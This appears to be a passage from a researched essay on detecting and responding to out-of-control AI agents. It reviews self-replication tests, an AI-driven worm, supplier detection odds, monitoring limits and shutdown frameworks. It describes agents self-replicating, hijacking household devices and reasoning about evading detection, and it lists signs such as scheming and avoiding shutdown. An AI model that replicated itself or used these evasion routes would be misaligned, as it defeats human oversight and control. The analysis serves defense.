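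*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reported tests of the whole sequence, including the break-in. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81 percent. OpenAI's models went from 0 percent for GPT-5 to 33 percent for GPT-5.4. These models could not copy themselves because their developers keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, so they installed a copy of a downloadable model instead. Qwen3.6-27B, which is downloadable and ran on a single chip, copied itself in 33 percent of attempts. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one computer to three others on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help.

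These percentages leave out attempts in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 attempts, and its success rate falls to 15 percent when those are counted. Air and colleagues had told the models to replicate, so the tests measure ability and provide little evidence about whether a model would replicate unprompted. The targets were also easy, because each had one known kind of weakness and no further defenses.

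In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It ran a downloadable model on the computers it took over, so its operator would pay nothing for each new infection, and an AI company's power to refuse or limit requests would be "structurally irrelevant". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in 15 trials, each lasting a week, the worm copied itself to an average of about 20 of the 33 machines on an isolated network. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the researchers did not try to make the worm stealthy.

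The newest tests come from Anthropic. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that GLM-5.2, the downloadable model Hugging Face used to analyze the July attack, could complete the whole process, as could stronger models. The tests were simplified, with some security steps removed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman calculated in October that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past rate.

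They were especially concerned about cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. In their tests, a small model got AI software running on eight of nine types of hardware. A replicator on such devices might take days to double in number, but there would be no central point from which to shut it off.

Anthropic sells access to models it keeps on its own servers, so it has a commercial interest in warnings about downloadable ones. But Air and colleagues independently found much the same thing, as did Guan and colleagues. Inference providers are still a good place to look for an agent that needs the most capable models, but they will miss one that can manage with a less capable model run locally, and local models are improving quickly.

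### Five suppliers or two

The more suppliers an agent needs, the more likely it is that at least one will notice something wrong. As a made-up example, suppose an agent needs a cloud computing company, an inference provider, a payment service, a web host and an internet provider, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent. If the agent has its own hardware and model and needs only a payment service and an internet provider, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8^2, or 36 percent.

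The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Five suppliers, each with a 20% chance of noticing | 67% |
| Two suppliers, each with a 20% chance | 36% |
| Two suppliers, each with a 40% chance | 64% |
| Five services, but one company provides three of them | 49% |
| Five suppliers, but only half of those that notice tell anyone | 41% |
| Five suppliers with a 20% chance per month, and an agent that finishes in a day | 4% |

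Better small models reduce the number of suppliers an agent needs. Closer attention from the remaining suppliers could make up for this, since two that each notice 40 percent of the time do almost as well as five that each notice 20 percent of the time. Identity checks on customers and rules that let suppliers compare suspicions might raise the chance of noticing. Speed also matters, as the last row of the table shows. Air and colleagues' chain of copies took less than three hours, so a supplier that reviews unusual accounts once a month would be no use against it.

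An AI agent that steals computing power avoids suppliers who might notice it, but its victims might notice it too. If it takes over 20 company servers and each owner has a 5 percent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. For 20 television boxes whose owners each have a 0.1 percent chance, it is 2 percent.

If an agent runs as several copies, investigators are more likely to find at least one but much less likely to find them all. Suppose that ten copies each have their own pair of suppliers and an independent 36 percent chance of being detected. The chance of detecting at least one is about 99 percent, and the chance of detecting all ten is about one in 27,000. Copies that never communicate leave no trail of contacts from one to the next, but they share a model and probably many habits, so investigators could learn from one captured copy what to look for in the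 others.

### Supplier reports as tips

Like a bystander who notices a strange neighbor, a supplier that notices a strange customer may stay silent, as OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Suppliers have no family loyalty to overcome, but they have other reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting their customers' privacy and their own reputation. One specialist told Bollinger and colleagues that companies were "deeply unlikely" to share safety data voluntarily and that only regulation would change this.

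*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), recommends that governments track computing resources and consider requiring companies to report AI risks and incidents. It also recommends protecting employees who raise the alarm. Tracking would work best for large data centers, which are few and conspicuous. It would do little about a single chip in an office and nothing about a hijacked appliance such as an oven.

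Even suppliers that are willing to report may each see too little. In a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that no central authority governs agents on the open internet. A cloud company might see a new customer using a lot of computing power, and a payment service an account with an odd pattern of income. Neither fact is alarming alone, so somebody would have to put them together, which nobody did with the reports about Axel Rudakubana.

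False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a provider serves 10 million agents, ten of them out of control, and its monitoring catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The monitoring would flag about 100,000 harmless agents, or about 11,000 for every dangerous one it caught.

This ratio is as bad as the one for screening a whole population for terrorists, but the provider can do more about it. It can pause a flagged agent and ask the customer to confirm what the agent is for, while police cannot treat 100,000 people that way. Pausing agents will interrupt some urgent work, and a written explanation proves little when an agent can write one itself. But a provider can tolerate many more false alarms than a police force can, and this may be the biggest advantage defenders have against agents that they lack against human attackers.

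### Judging an agent by its behavior

For AI, the nearest equivalent of behavioral threat assessment is to test a model before release and monitor its behavior afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, efforts to avoid shutdown, unauthorized acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in behavior. It combines them into a scale from 0, for normal operation, to 5, when corrective measures no longer work and harm is widespread.

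The signs resemble the warning behaviors in the TRAP-18, but most of the scale describes the state of the world, like a national terrorism threat level. Level 3, for example, means that several incidents have shown a consistent pattern across different uses of AI, which does not show a company which of its agents to stop. The institute says that all seven signs have already appeared in experiments or in real use. As with extreme talk among young men, it is hard to know how often such signs lead to serious harm.

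Researchers can run the same model thousands of times in different situations and record what it does, which they can't do with a person. This lets them collect the kind of forward-looking evidence that tests of terrorism assessment tools lack. But Somani and colleagues warn that a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. A test also covers only the model as the developer released it, and anyone who downloads a model can alter it afterwards.

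Once an agent is loose, monitors can look for unusual behavior. An AI security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that "we never really succeeded" at automatically flagging strange activity on servers, despite years of trying. Lists of known threat patterns, compiled by people, had worked better. Such lists suit attacks that many victims have already seen, but are poorly suited to an agent that writes new tools for each job. Another specialist said security teams don't usually record whether an attack involved AI, because they don't need to know that to stop it. Without such records, nobody can work out which signs separate dangerous agents from the rest.

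A software engineer in the same study thought it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, because agents increasingly use the same devices and accounts as people. The engineer suggested defending against agents as if they were human intruders. This is sensible because defenders may be unable to tell the two apart, but it doesn't deal with the agents' speed or numbers.

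### Patching and access limits

The equivalents of barriers and locks are software patches, limits on what each account can do, and divisions between parts of a network. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes that these basic measures, along with isolating infected machines and canceling stolen passwords, would still stop Guan and colleagues' worm from spreading. However, the worm used public security notices to exploit three weaknesses that became known after its model was trained. Publishing a warning can therefore help an agent until everyone has installed the patch.

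Displacement is likely to be worse with agents than with people. A driver who finds one street blocked has to travel to another, but an agent can try a different computer with almost no effort. But a patch can protect far more targets than steel posts on a street, because it protects every machine that installs it. Cheap household devices are the weak point because many rarely receive updates.

Repeated attempts can also defeat a defense that stops most single attempts. In Air and colleagues' tests, attempts by copies at the third step of a chain succeeded about 6 percent of the time. At that rate, an agent that can try 50 times has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94^50), assuming nobody reacts to the failures. If each failed attempt has a 20 percent chance of alerting someone who then shuts the agent out, its chance of ever succeeding falls to about 24 percent. If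 the chance of an alert is only 2 percent, its chance of ever succeeding is about 76 percent. An agent can keep trying only while its failures go unnoticed, and Hugging Face's experience suggests that they are sometimes noticed.

Arrest and prison don't deter an AI agent, so hardening may deter it no more than it deters a human attacker who expects to die. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that strong defenses might still deter an AI system by making it less sure that it could take control. That could work on an agent that would lose something by revealing itself, such as its only copy or its access to a valuable network, but an agent with a thousand copies could risk one of them on almost any attack.

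### Responding to an agent already at large

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of four exercises RAND ran in 2025, in which players advised the US president during a huge cyberattack. In the scenario, the attack had hit vehicles, drones and power and water systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the first round, nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

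The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, perhaps against Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, and they could hardly do both. Human lone attackers rarely create this problem, because police usually identify them soon afterwards and no other state is under suspicion.

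The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centers that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Most of these are forms of hardening. The government would have depended on the companies that owned the affected networks to tell it what the agents were doing.

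The exercises show what such a group would want to know in a crisis, but not how likely the crisis is, because the researchers wrote the scenario. About two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and other organizations, so officials under real pressure might choose differently. Many players thought that by the second round it might be almost impossible to respond effectively.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three last resorts for that situation and found none of them reliable. The first is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. This might do more harm to people than to the AI, and other countries could mistake it for a nuclear attack. The second is to shut down the internet, which would be very difficult because the network has so many alternative routes,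 and societies now depend on it. The third is to release another AI program to hunt the first, which remains speculative and could also get out of control. Vermeer considered only measures that the United States could take alone, quickly and on a global scale, so he left out more limited steps such as cutting power to particular data centers.

Gruetzemacher's framework includes those limited steps. He identifies five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, electric power, factories and robots. Responders would first cut the system off from these, then remove it before restoring service, since any surviving copies could start again. He sorts the measures into three levels of severity. The lowest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, the middle includes shutting down networks, and the highest includes turning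 off electric power despite the enormous harm to the public.

He also recommends different responses to deliberate and accidental loss of control. If an AI system is working to undermine human control, officials would escalate their response step by step. For accidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for anyone to follow, he proposes automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market crashes. Circuit-breakers are more practical in the short term because they act fast enough to matter, companies could install them now, and a false alarm would usually cause only a temporary interruption.

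Choosing between the two responses requires knowing what kind of incident is under way, and the RAND players could not tell for much of the time. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework and says the response should still work if detection is poor. That seems optimistic for anything beyond automatic circuit-breakers, because officials are unlikely to turn off a country's electricity without strong evidence of what they are fighting. The framework also fits a large AI system better than a small one. An agent that needs a data center will stop when the data center loses power, but copies on household devices would stop only if the power or the network went down for everyone. If such copies doubled every three days, there would be about a thousand times as many after a month, and a week's delay in deciding would leave officials facing five times as many.

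Gruetzemacher therefore focuses largely on preparation. He recommends backup power and secure supplies of food and medicine, so that a shutdown would do less harm and officials would be more willing to order one. He also wants physical shutdown controls that software cannot override.
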